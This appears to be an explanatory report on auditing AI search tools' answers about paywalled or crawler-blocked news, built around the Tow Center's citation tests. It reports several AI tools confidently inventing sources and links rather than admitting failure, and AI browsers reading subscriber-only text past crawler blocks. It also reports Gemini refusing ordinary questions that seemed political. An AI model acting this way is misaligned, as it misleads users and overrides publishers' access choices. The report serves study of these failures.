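# AI answers about news articles behind paywalls or crawler blocks

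## Recording what the tool was able to read

AI search tools such as ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot search the web and answer questions in prose. People ask them about news articles, such as what a report found or where a quotation came from. Often the tools aren't allowed to read the article. Some publishers charge for access, and many, whether or not they charge, ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away. The tool can then decline to answer, use a copy from another website, piece the story together from other outlets' coverage, or guess and possibly credit the wrong publication.

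The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, at Columbia University's journalism school, has done much of the journalism research testing these tools. It publishes its results in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, from March 2025, tested the tools on twenty publishers, some of which admitted AI search programs and some of which refused them. The researchers expected the tools to answer correctly about the publishers that admitted them and to give no answer about the rest.

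Neither expectation held, but the researchers could not have formed either one without knowing what each tool could read. A correct answer is an ordinary success if the article was open, but if it was closed, an auditor has to ask where the words came from. The auditor therefore begins with the article's access status, which is what a given tool was permitted and able to read of it on the day of the test.

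### Robots.txt and the three kinds of visitor

Robots.txt is a public file in which a website asks named automated visitors to stay out of all or part of it. Anyone can read it by adding "/robots.txt" to the site's home address. The convention dates from the 1990s and compliance is voluntary. OpenAI announced its support in August 2023, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, recount. A publisher that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search results but to stay out of OpenAI's training data can write:

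```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

In a robots.txt rule, a slash stands for the whole site, and an asterisk in place of a name covers every crawler that has no rule of its own. Among the robots.txt files that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected from the million most visited websites, 64.1% had only these catch-all rules, so an auditor who doesn't find "GPTBot" in a file still has to check whether a catch-all rule blocks it.

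The two names in the example belong to crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and collect their text. GPTBot is OpenAI's training crawler, and the text it collects may be used to train future models. OAI-SearchBot is a search crawler that gathers pages so ChatGPT's search features can find them. If a site blocks OAI-SearchBot, ChatGPT's search answers will not draw on the site, though a bare link can still appear. OpenAI also runs ChatGPT-User, a user-triggered fetcher that opens a page when a user's question calls for it. Publishers can set separate rules for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, and OpenAI's search system takes about 24 hours to adjust to a change.

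For ChatGPT-User the position is looser. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply", since a person started the visit. That has not always been its policy. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, the company removed wording on December 9, 2025 under which ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt like the other two. Google likewise writes that its own user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules". A line that refuses a fetcher therefore records the publisher's wish, and it may not have stopped anything. (Whether crawlers always obey the lines that do apply to them is itself in dispute.)

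Google's and Microsoft's arrangements are harder to determine from the file. Google has no crawler called Google-Extended, though the name suggests one. Google's ordinary crawlers fetch the page, and the Google-Extended rule governs whether the company may use the text to train future Gemini models and for grounding in the Gemini app and on Vertex AI, its platform for developers. Grounding means supplying pages from the search index to the model while it answers.

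It does not cover AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results, or AI Mode, the conversational version of search. Google counts both as part of Google Search. Until June 2026, a publisher could opt out of them only by also leaving Google's main index, as Press Gazette's *Google regulation crackdown in UK over AI use of publisher content* explains. That month the UK's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers opt out, and Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a separate switch. The switch had reached sites worldwide by August 31, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026). Because an article can be closed to the Gemini app but open to AI Overviews, an access record that lists only "Google" is not specific enough.

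Copilot has no separate search crawler that publishers can block. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, uses a single crawl for both its search results and Copilot's answers, according to Microsoft's *Bing Introduces Support for the data-nosnippet HTML Attribute*. Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025) noted that no publisher in the March 2025 test had blocked Copilot. This is probably because blocking the crawler would also remove them from Bing's search results.

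Publishers restrict Copilot with tags inside individual pages. Search Engine Journal reported in February 2026 that NOARCHIVE keeps a page out of Copilot's answers, while NOCACHE limits Copilot to the page's address, title and snippet (the short extract under a search result). Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* reports that Microsoft will replace this system, honouring new preferences from February 1, 2027 and no longer treating the old tags as AI controls after March 1.

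### How many news sites block

Most of the biggest news sites in the US and UK block at least some AI bots. For *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, the digital PR company BuzzStream checked the robots.txt files of the fifty most visited news sites in each country, with duplicates removed, for eleven AI names. Of these sites, 79% refused at least one training bot and 71% refused at least one "retrieval" bot, a category that included both OAI-SearchBot and the user-triggered fetchers. Tobitt (2026) reported the results in January 2026 in *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training*.

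The table shows BuzzStream's rates alongside a wider 2026 count by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body. For *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, IPTC read the files of about 500 publishers.

| Name in robots.txt | Operator and purpose | About 100 largest US and UK sites | About 500 publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Common Crawl, a public web archive much used for training | 75% | 41.3% |
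| anthropic-ai | Anthropic, training (old name) | 72% | 34.2% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic, training | 69% | 37.5% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity, search | 67% | 29.7% |
| Claude-Web | Anthropic, live retrieval | 66% | 30.3% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI, training | 62% | 38.1% |
| Applebot-Extended | Apple, training | 61% | 29.5% |
| OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI, search | 49% | 20.0% |
| Google-Extended | Google, training and Gemini's answers | 46% | 29.9% |
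| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI, user-triggered | 40% | 24.8% |
| Perplexity-User | Perplexity, user-triggered | 17% | 18.7% |

The 79% figure applies to very large sites. Half of the publishers in IPTC's count (50.9%) blocked none of the 63 crawler names it tracks, and only 1.2% blocked Bing's crawler. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 34.2% of 3,668 news outlets blocked GPTBot, rising to 55.4% among those that a media-rating site scores high for factual reporting. An auditor who samples well-regarded newspapers will therefore find more blocks than one who samples news sites at random.

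The 71% figure needs more careful interpretation because Claude-Web contributes so much to it. Anthropic's help page listed ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User, but not Claude-Web, when Search Engine Journal checked it on October 30, 2026. IPTC found that 18.3% of publishers blocked Claude-User, compared with 30.3% for Claude-Web. Some publishers seem to be blocking a crawler name that is no longer used while allowing its successor, Claude-User.

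The figures for blanket blocking are even less reliable. BuzzStream reports that 14% of all the sites it studied refuse every bot and 18% refuse none. Tobitt reports that 34% of the top fifty refuse every bot. That is seventeen sites, already more than the fourteen that BuzzStream's figure implies for the full hundred. Published tallies are useful for choosing a sample, but the auditor has to open the file for the article under test.

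### Paywalls and server blocks

Paywalls restrict readers, and publishers build them in several ways. A metered paywall allows a certain number of free articles before it asks for payment. The reader's browser often stores the count, so a visitor with no history may get the full text. A client-side paywall sends the full text to the browser and covers it with a notice, so software that reads the page's code still gets the article. *MIT Technology Review*, *National Geographic* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* use this kind, according to CJR's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025). A server-side paywall, as at the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg, withholds the full text until the site confirms the reader's subscription.

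Publishers can also block programs at the server. OpenAI tells advertisers whose pages its crawlers cannot reach that a crawler first checks robots.txt and stops if the file disallows it. If the file allows it, the crawler must still pass any bot protection the site runs, from companies such as Cloudflare or Akamai. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who directs search strategy at the *Telegraph*, told BuzzStream that robots.txt alone is "almost wholly ineffective" and that blocking has to happen at the server. Some publishers use an allowlist, which admits a few named programs and refuses all other automated visitors. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Times* and *Le Monde*, among others, admitted OpenAI's crawlers but refused those of its rivals, which they attribute to licensing deals.

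An article is blocked if its publisher's robots.txt or server refuses the AI tool in question, whether or not readers pay. AP News is free to read but refuses all eleven of the names BuzzStream checked. The *Washington Post* charges readers but allowed OpenAI's search crawler in November 2024, according to CJR's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024). The *New York Times* has both a paywall and a crawler block. Knowing that an article is paywalled is therefore no substitute for looking up the crawler rules, and an auditor who uses "paywalled" and "blocked" interchangeably will misclassify a good part of any sample.

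### How a search tool composes an answer

When someone asks a tool to summarise a particular article, the model first turns the request into one or more search queries, which Microsoft calls grounding queries. Microsoft's *The AI Performance dashboard* describes a display that shows site owners which pages each query led Copilot to cite. One query can lead to several pages, and several queries can lead to the same page.

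A search index then returns a list of results, each with an address, a title and a snippet. The index may belong to a different company from the one that runs the tool. Microsoft states in *Building a new AI economy that creates value for everyone* (2026) that its Web IQ service already supplies web material to ChatGPT as well as to Copilot.

Next, the tool may open some of the pages, take their stored text from the index, or do neither. Finally, the model writes an answer from what it has gathered and what it retains from training, and attaches links.

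A restriction can affect one of these steps without affecting the others. If a publisher has set NOCACHE, Copilot can use only the title and a snippet, but its answer can still look like a summary of the article. A link under an answer is also weak evidence that the tool opened the page, because the tool could have taken the address from the list of results.

When the article is a restricted one, the content of the answer can have six origins:

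- Direct reading: the tool, or the index behind it, obtained the text from the publisher's own page.
- Licensed feed: the publisher supplied the text under contract, for instance through the Microsoft marketplace that eight publishers had joined by the time of AdExchanger's *Microsoft To Publishers* (2026).
- Copy: the tool read the same article on another website, which had republished it with the publisher's permission (a syndicated copy) or without it (an unauthorised copy).
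- Secondary coverage: the tool read other people's reports, posts or comments about the article or its subject.
- Training memory: the model reproduced what it had absorbed from the article, or from text about it, before its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains no new material.
- Guess: the model had no text about the article's contents and generated something plausible from the question, the headline or the address.

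Real answers combine these origins. A reconstruction is an account that a tool assembles from copies, fragments and secondary coverage without opening the original. The access record does not show which origin produced a given answer, but it can make some of them unlikely before the test begins. Direct reading and a licensed feed are both improbable if the article sits behind a server-side paywall, the tool has no subscription, and the publisher has no deal with the company that makes the tool. If the article appeared after the training cutoff, the answer cannot come from the model's training data.

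### Filling in the record

Each record covers one article and one tool. The example below uses an October 2025 test in which CJR asked several products for the full text of a subscriber-only article in *MIT Technology Review*. The entries are limited to what an outsider can recover from the published account. The unknowns are details that typically get lost when nobody records them on the day.

| Entry | How to establish it | ChatGPT and the *MIT Technology Review* article |
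|---|---|---|
| Article | Headline, address, date of publication | A subscriber-only piece of about 9,000 words |
| Tool | Product, mode, model version; any login to the publisher's site | ChatGPT's standard interface; version unknown |
| Time | Date and hour of the question | October 2025 |
| Robots.txt | Save the whole file; mark the rule that applies to each of the company's visitors | Refuses OpenAI's crawlers; exact lines unknown |
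| Page tags | Search the page's code for NOARCHIVE, NOCACHE and similar | Unknown |
| Paywall | Open the page logged out and search its code for the article's last sentence | Client-side |
| Server block | Ask the publisher | Unknown |
| Deals and lawsuits | Public announcements, court filings | Unknown |
| Access status | Permitted? Able? | Not permitted; ChatGPT responded that it could not access the article |

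The record needs separate answers for whether the tool was permitted to read the article and whether it was able to, as the same article shows. CJR made the same request to Atlas, a browser with an AI agent that OpenAI had released that month, and to Perplexity's browser, Comet. Both returned the full text. To a website, these browsers look like a person using ordinary Chrome, so a rule against OpenAI's crawlers did not block them, and because the paywall was client-side, the site had already sent the full text to the browser. The last line of the record for Atlas would read "crawlers refused, text available."

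The outcome for a *Wall Street Journal* article would depend on the login, because an AI browser can read whatever a subscriber has unlocked. Atlas also seemed to avoid the sites of media companies that were suing OpenAI. That restriction came from the tool and would not appear in any publisher's file, which is why there is a line on lawsuits.

The date of a test matters as much as the tool, because publishers change which crawlers they allow. *MIT Technology Review* allowed OpenAI's search crawler when the Tow Center ran its test in November 2024. CJR reported that ChatGPT, given a quotation from one of the magazine's articles, nevertheless cited the website *Government Technology*, which had syndicated the piece. By October 2025 the magazine was blocking OpenAI's crawlers. Someone who checked its robots.txt then and applied the result to the 2024 test would wrongly conclude that a block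 had led ChatGPT to cite the copy. The citation has to count as an error made while the search crawler was allowed.

Sources also conflict on the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post*. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, using files collected in September 2025, list both as admitting OpenAI's crawlers. A few months later, Tobitt lists both among the sites that refuse every bot. The publishers may have changed their rules, or Tobitt may have interpreted the files differently from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. Saved copies would show which explanation is right. Common Crawl keeps dated robots.txt files, but its releases held valid ones for only about 409,000 of the top million sites on average, so an auditor cannot count on recovering a file later. Because OpenAI's search system needs 24 hours to reflect changes to the file, it makes sense to save a copy the day before the test as well.

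The form will need another line in 2027. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026 that they will honour a shared robots.txt rule against AI training, but Search Engine Journal reports that they will apply it differently. If a site uses the shared rule without mentioning Google-Extended, Google plans to treat Google-Extended as disallowed, which also stops Gemini from using the site's pages for live answers. Microsoft will treat training and live answers as separate choices. The same two lines in robots.txt may therefore stop the Gemini app from using an article in live answers but still let Copilot use it.

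### What robots.txt cannot reveal

Several entries in the record stay uncertain because an outsider can't confirm them from a site's robots.txt file. The file doesn't show server blocks. An auditor could test for one by sending a request under GPTBot's name, but OpenAI publishes the network addresses its crawlers use, and a site that checks them may refuse the auditor and admit the real crawler. Outsiders also can't see Google's setting for AI Overviews, which the owner controls in Search Console, a private account for managing a site's presence in Google. Licensing contracts are public only if someone announces them.

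The file may not reflect what the publisher intended. Anthony Katsur, head of the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, said in January 2026 that his staff had examined a large share of publishers' instructions to AI bots and found "a lot of typos", as Tobitt reported. An instruction that misspells a crawler's name has no effect, and a correctly spelt one applies only to a crawler that uses that name. At the time of the March 2025 test, the crawlers behind DeepSeek and xAI's Grok had no publicly known names, so publishers could not name them in the file.

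Blocking crawlers also doesn't affect text that has already left the publisher's site. A rule added today has no effect on a model trained last year, or on a syndication partner's page if the partner's own rules are more permissive. If a tool searches another company's index, the rule for that company's crawler may be the one that matters. A publisher could block all three of OpenAI's bots but allow Bing's, and its text could still reach ChatGPT through Microsoft. Only OpenAI and Microsoft could find out from their logs whether that happens for a particular article.

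## Asking the tool to name the source of a quotation

Once the access record is filled in, the easiest question to score is where a passage came from. The auditor copies a few sentences from an article, pastes them into the tool and asks for the headline, publisher, date and URL. The auditor already knows the right answers, so nobody has to judge whether a summary is fair or complete.

The Tow Center has run two tests that asked AI tools to name the source of a quotation. The first, in November 2024, covered only ChatGPT. The second compared eight tools. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) announced it on March 5, 2025, in *Tow Center's Latest Report on AI Search Engines*, and Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* gives the full account. Newer products have replaced the ones in both tests, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still worth studying, partly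 for its flaws.

### Choosing the quotations

Each test used 200 excerpts, ten from each of twenty publishers. CJR describes the publishers in the first test as a mix of those that had deals with OpenAI, those that were suing it, and unaffiliated ones that either allowed or blocked its search crawler. Forty of the excerpts came from the four publishers that blocked the crawler. For the second test, the researchers chose ten articles at random from each publisher, picked the excerpts by hand and gave all 200 to each of the eight tools, for 1,600 queries.

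The researchers used an excerpt only if pasting it into a search engine brought up the original article among the first three results. The search engine could be Google or Bing in 2024, and it was Google in 2025. A wrong answer may reveal little about the tool if the passage is missing from the searchable web or if many other sites rank above the original. The rule excluded such passages, so a person could have traced every excerpt in these samples with an ordinary search.

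Under this rule, the researchers discarded any excerpt on which Google failed, so its perfect record on the rest results from the selection. The scores show how AI tools handle passages that are easy to find, but they don't measure how much better Google is at this task in general. Copilot searches through Bing, so the 2025 excerpts may have been somewhat harder for it than a check on Google would suggest.

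The samples included only articles that a large search engine had indexed, so a tool that can consult such an index may match a passage from a blocked publisher to a headline and a web address without opening the article.

TechBetter's *AI search engines are mostly wrong* reproduces the 2025 prompt, which gave the excerpt and asked for "the headline, original publisher, publication date, and URL" of the source article. The prompt didn't mention what to do if the search failed. Some tools might have declined more often if it had. An auditor can test this by running every excerpt with and without a line inviting the tool to report that it found nothing. Few users would think to add that line, so the results without it are probably the better guide to what users would see.

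### ChatGPT in November 2024

The search feature the Tow Center tested ran on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had fine-tuned for the purpose, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*. ChatGPT gave the right publisher, date and web address for 47 of the 200 quotations. The other 153 answers were partly or entirely wrong. Only seven responses contained an expression of doubt, which the researchers defined as a term like "appears" or "might", or a statement that ChatGPT couldn't locate the article. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports 146 "confidently wrong" answers, or 73% of the total, which is the 153 minus those seven.

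Crawler blocks can't explain most of these errors. Even if ChatGPT got all forty quotations from the blocking publishers wrong, it would still have made 113 errors on the 160 quotations from other publishers (71%). The *New York Post* and *The Atlantic* had licensing deals with OpenAI and allowed all its crawlers, yet CJR found that ChatGPT frequently cited their articles inaccurately. It rarely identified quotations from *Mother Jones* and the *Washington Post*, which also allowed the search crawler. It also credited the *New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI and blocking its crawlers, with quotations from other publishers' articles.

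In one answer, ChatGPT misattributed a quotation from a letter to the editor that the *Orlando Sentinel* published on November 19, 2024. It credited the quotation to "What Trump's Win Means for LGBTQ+ Rights", an article that *Time* magazine published on November 9. The *Time* article was real, so a user who only checked that it existed would have missed the error. More than a third of ChatGPT's responses contained incorrect citations of this sort.

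The *Sentinel* belongs to a group of papers suing OpenAI, and OpenAI listed *Time* among its partners, but a single case can't show whether either fact influenced the answer, or whether ChatGPT would repeat the mistake. The researchers typically got a different answer when they repeated a query. On one attempt at a quotation from the *Washington Post*, ChatGPT named the *New York Times*, gave the wrong date and attached no source. On another, it got the publisher, article and date right and supplied a working link. CJR thought the likely cause was the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are.

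### Labelling the answers of eight tools

The March 2025 test covered ChatGPT, Perplexity and its paid version Perplexity Pro, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek's search tool, and two versions of xAI's Grok. The researchers scored each answer by hand on whether it had the right article, publisher and web address, then gave it a label. The examples in the last column show how the definitions apply.

| Label | Definition | Example |
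|---|---|---|
| Correct | All three attributes right | The right headline and newspaper, with a link to the original |
| Correct but incomplete | Some attributes right, others missing | The right article and newspaper, with no link |
| Partially incorrect | Some attributes right, others wrong | The right article and newspaper, with an invented link |
| Completely incorrect | All three attributes wrong or missing | Another newspaper's article on a similar subject |
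| Not provided | No information | A statement that the tool could not find the article |
| Crawler blocked | The publisher's robots.txt refuses the tool's crawler | Any answer about such a publisher |

The "Crawler blocked" category describes the publisher's rule, while the other five describe the answer, so it doesn't belong in the same list. A tool can give a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer about a publisher that blocks its crawler. An auditor who copies this scheme should record access status in a separate column, so that every answer gets both an access status and a score.

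The two tests also counted different things as wrong. In 2024 the researchers scored the publisher, the address and the date. In 2025 they still asked for the date but scored the article's identity instead of the date. ChatGPT had 153 wrong answers in the first test and 134 in the second. The difference doesn't measure improvement, because the criteria changed and the number of excerpts from blocking publishers rose from forty to seventy.

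Across all eight tools, more than 60% of the answers were wrong. That figure includes partially incorrect answers, some of which named the right source but got the link wrong. Perplexity answered 37% of the queries incorrectly and Grok 3 answered 94% incorrectly. Writers who cite the study sometimes describe the overall figure too narrowly. For example, *The Rise of AI Search* describes AI search engines as citing incorrect news sources 60% of the time.

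Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 had citations that led to error pages, and the Columbia Journalism Review notes that it often invented a URL even after identifying the article correctly. Some of the 94% are therefore correct identifications with useless links. More than half of Gemini's responses also had fabricated or broken links, and Grok 2 tended to link to a publisher's homepage instead of the article. DeepSeek's main failing was crediting excerpts to the wrong source, which it did 115 times out of 200.

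A user discovers a dead link by clicking on it. A working link to the wrong newspaper is harder to catch, because the user has to read the page and notice that the quotation isn't there. It is therefore better to publish separate scores for the publisher, the article and the link, alongside any combined label.

The researchers also looked for expressions of doubt, as they had in 2024. ChatGPT signalled a lack of confidence in fifteen of its 200 responses and never declined to answer. Even if all fifteen of those responses were wrong, 119 of its 134 errors came without a warning. Hedging helps users spot errors only if a tool hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right. To compare those rates, an auditor has to record hedging for every answer, including the correct ones.

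### Error rates and declined answers

A tool can avoid wrong answers by declining to answer, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool declined. If *N* is the number of questions, *D* the number declined and *W* the number answered wrongly, then:

- share declined = *D* / *N*
- error rate among answered questions = *W* / (*N* − *D*)
- wrong answers as a share of all questions = *W* / *N*

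The last figure equals the error rate among answered questions multiplied by the share of questions the tool answered. It falls if the tool becomes more accurate or declines to answer more often.

In the March 2025 test, Perplexity Pro, at $20 a month, and Grok 3, at $40, gave more correct answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones. The Columbia Journalism Review says this is mainly because the paid tools tended to give a definite answer where the free ones declined.

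The first two columns below use invented numbers to show how this can happen. The third gives Copilot's actual results, as TechSpot reported them: 104 declined, 16 completely correct, 14 "partially correct" and 66 completely incorrect. "Partially correct" could mean either "correct but incomplete" or "partially incorrect", so Copilot's error figures are ranges.

| | Free tool (invented) | Paid tool (invented) | Copilot, 2025 |
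|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Declined | 60 | 10 | 104 |
| Right | 80 | 95 | 16 |
| Wrong | 60 | 95 | 66 to 80 |
| Share declined | 30% | 5% | 52% |
| Error rate among answered questions | 43% | 50% | 69% to 83% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30% | 47.5% | 33% to 40% |

The invented paid tool answers fifty more questions than the free one, with fifteen more right answers and thirty-five more wrong ones. Whether that makes it the better product depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each right answer earns one point, each declined question earns nothing, and each wrong answer loses *c* points, the extra answers add 15 − 35*c* points, so the paid tool scores higher only if *c* is below about 0.43. The penalty might be that small for someone idly curious about a quotation, but it is surely far higher for a reporter who intends to print the attribution.

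Copilot, by contrast, gave fewer answers, which is the main reason its users saw fewer wrong ones. It answered between 33% and 40% of all questions wrongly, about the same as Perplexity's 37%, but fully identified only 16 of the 200 excerpts. When it did answer, it was wrong at least as often as ChatGPT, whose rate was 67%.

Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered. The other seven gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

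A tool may also decline for reasons unrelated to access. Gemini refused some questions because the excerpt seemed to concern politics, even when the publisher allowed Google's AI to access its articles. It replied that it couldn't help with elections and political figures and suggested an ordinary Google search. If an auditor counts such replies as acknowledgements that Gemini couldn't access the article, the audit will overstate how often it acknowledged being blocked. Recording the stated reason for each refusal separately helps avoid this error.

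### Results for blocked and permitted publishers

The researchers expected the tools to answer only about publishers that allowed them access. Checking this requires separate scores for publishers that blocked the tools and those that didn't. Plagiarism Today reports that, of the seventy excerpts from publishers that blocked ChatGPT, the tool answered three fully and four in part, and got the other sixty-three wrong.

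The results for publishers that allowed ChatGPT access can be calculated by subtraction. ChatGPT gave 134 wrong answers in all, 71 of them about the 130 excerpts from these publishers. TechSpot reports that 28% of ChatGPT's answers, or 56 of 200, were completely correct, and 53 of those were about excerpts from these publishers.

| Tool and publishers' rule | Excerpts | Correct | Correct in part | Wrong | Declined |
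|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, refused | 70 | 3 | 4 | 63 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, permitted | 130 | 53 | 6 | 71 | 0 |
| Gemini, refused | 100 | 0 | 2 | 73 | 25 |
| Copilot, permitted | 200 | 16 | 14 | 66 | 104 |

ChatGPT's error rate was 90% for publishers that blocked its crawler and 55% for those that permitted it. ChatGPT seldom identified articles it wasn't supposed to read, as a publisher would hope, but it still gave an answer. Blocking the crawler therefore mostly replaced a mixture of right and wrong attributions with nearly all wrong ones, rather than removing the publisher from ChatGPT's answers.

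The gap doesn't prove that the blocks caused the extra errors. The two groups, of seven and thirteen publishers, may differ in other ways, such as how widely other sites republish their work. More than half of ChatGPT's errors also involved publishers that allowed its crawler, so lack of access was clearly not the only cause.

Gemini came closer to the expected behaviour for blocked publishers, declining a quarter of the questions, but it got 73 of the 75 it answered wrong. It did hardly better with the ten of the twenty publishers that allowed its crawler, and it gave only one completely correct response in the whole test. Grok and DeepSeek don't appear in the table because publishers had no crawler names to block for them.

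The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of ninety excerpts from articles it should not have been able to read. Plagiarism Today puts the number at 26. The free version identified all ten excerpts from *National Geographic*, which had refused Perplexity's crawlers, charged readers for the articles and had no formal relationship with the company.

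Ten out of ten is striking for a publisher that had refused the tool access, and it is unlikely to be luck. Plagiarism Today takes it as clear evidence that Perplexity ignored robots.txt. The Columbia Journalism Review writes only that Perplexity "may have disregarded" the magazine's preferences, and acknowledges that a tool could learn about a restricted article from openly available publications that mention it. This more careful reading is right, because the question asked only for a headline, publisher, date and address, all of which a search result can supply, and the researchers had chosen excerpts that Google could match to the original. The answers show that Perplexity could connect the magazine's sentences with the magazine's pages, but it would take a different test to show whether it fetched those pages itself. Neither company answered the researchers' requests for comment.

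The *National Geographic* excerpts also strongly affect the total. Plagiarism Today counts 26 fully correct answers from the free version about blocked publishers, and ten of those are for *National Geographic*. Without them, the score falls to 16 out of about 80, or 20%. An auditor should therefore publish results for each publisher as well as the total.

### Publishers with licensing deals

Licensing deals typically give AI companies direct access to a publisher's text, so if lack of access were the main cause of wrong answers, articles from publishers with deals should have been the easiest to identify. This was roughly true for *Time*, which had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the most accurately identified publishers in the March 2025 test, although neither company's tools identified all ten of its excerpts.

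The *San Francisco Chronicle* fared much worse, even though its owner, Hearst, had a content partnership with OpenAI and the paper allowed OpenAI's search crawler. ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts and didn't provide a link. Perplexity had a partnership with the *Texas Tribune*, yet Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for three of the paper's ten excerpts.

Ten excerpts are too few to rank publishers. One correct answer out of ten is compatible with an underlying success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The *Chronicle*'s result still shows that a deal doesn't guarantee accurate citation. Mark Howard, *Time*'s chief operating officer, told the researchers that the AI companies intended to display partners' content accurately but hadn't committed to being 100% accurate.

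A deal settles whether a tool may use an article, but the tool's search still has to find the article and match it to the excerpt. That step often failed when the researchers ran the test in February 2025.

### The "atypical test" objection

OpenAI responded to the November 2024 results by saying that misattribution was hard to address without data and methodology that the Tow Center had "withheld", and it called the study "an atypical test of our product". CJR replied that the researchers had described their methods and observations to OpenAI before publication but had not shared the data. They released the data with the article.

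The second complaint is partly fair. People do ask where a quotation comes from, but they probably don't often paste in an excerpt and request its headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers acknowledged in their account of the 2025 test that the design may not reflect typical behaviour. They defended the task because an ordinary search engine does it easily, and because it let them check systematically whether a tool could find and cite a publisher's work. Given the crawler restrictions, they didn't expect the tools to answer everything, but they did expect them to decline or express uncertainty when they couldn't find the source.

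That defence works for the claim that the tools gave wrong answers with unwarranted confidence, because inventing a source for even one kind of question shows that a tool can invent sources. It doesn't justify using 60% as an estimate of how often people get wrong answers about the news. Someone who asks what a report found gives the tool a topic, names and perhaps a headline to search for. An excerpt may contain none of these, and a tool that reduces it to a few search terms can lose the exact wording that identifies it.

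When the researchers asked for comment in 2025, only OpenAI and Microsoft replied, and neither addressed the specific findings. OpenAI's statement was nearly identical to its earlier one, although the version the Columbia Journalism Review printed lacked the two complaints. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to improve citation accuracy and that publishers could use robots.txt to manage how they appeared in search. Microsoft said it respected robots.txt and the wishes of websites that did not want their content used with its generative AI models.

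The researchers also acknowledged that they ran each excerpt through each tool only once, and that anyone repeating the prompts would probably get different outputs. This variation matters much less for the totals than for individual cases. Across 200 excerpts, lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel out, so a second run of the same version of ChatGPT would probably have moved its 67% error rate by only a few points. For any one excerpt, a single run can't show whether the tool never finds the source or finds it half the time. An auditor who wants to publish an example should run it several times and report how often the error appeared.

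The researchers could also see only robots.txt and could not detect server blocks. If any of the thirteen publishers that seemed to permit ChatGPT were blocking it at the server, some of the 71 errors in that group should be counted with those of the blocked publishers. The true error rate for articles that ChatGPT could read might then be lower than 55%.

### No known repeat on 2026 models

Howard told the researchers in 2025, "Today is the worst that the product will ever be." Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the quotation test on 2026 models, so it can't show whether he was right. The recent audits test other skills. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun and seven co-authors, 2026) tested six chatbots on same-day news, and many of them scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*.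 Choosing among listed answers is easier than finding an unnamed article, so those scores don't show progress since the 2025 test.

The old scores are nevertheless a poor guide to current products, because the tools now search differently. In August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison described one such change on his blog, citing figures from Promptwatch, a company that tracks chatbots' responses to automated prompts. The share of ChatGPT's search queries containing the "site:" operator, which limits a search to one website, had stayed below 0.5% for weeks. It jumped to between 16% and 17% on August 8, around the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Promptwatch's figures cover only the prompts it tracks, but they suggest that ChatGPT now often searches within a chosen site. This could help it confirm that a passage came from a particular newspaper, or lead it to search the wrong newspaper's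 site if its first guess is mistaken.

Anyone who repeats the test should also record whether the tool searched the web. The Tow Center returned to this problem in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT denied that it had happened. Two days after the attack, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. More coverage existed by then, so the two results aren't fully comparable. But OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, and the Tow Center concluded that the answers differed because ChatGPT had used its search only the second time.

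AI companies use automated systems to decide which questions justify a search, since searching costs money and takes time, and they don't disclose how those systems work. If the quotation test were repeated, recording whether the tool searched would help show whether a wrong answer came from the decision not to search, or from the search results or how the model used them. Under the 2025 labels, all of these errors count as "completely incorrect".

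## Asking the tool about the story itself

Readers usually ask AI tools about the news itself, such as what is happening with a strike or how many people died in an earthquake. A tool can answer such questions fully and correctly from other outlets' coverage, without opening or even finding the article the auditor has in mind.

A good answer about a blocked article is hard to interpret. The auditor has to decide in advance whether to check that the answer is true, that it contains what a particular article reported, or that it credits the publisher. An answer can pass any one of these checks and fail the other two.

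### What each kind of question can show

Three large audits have asked AI tools about news stories, each in a different way. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested four models on Canadian articles, some of them behind paywalls. Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on facts from BBC News, which restricts AI crawlers. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged answers to questions that their audiences had typed into search engines. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters.)

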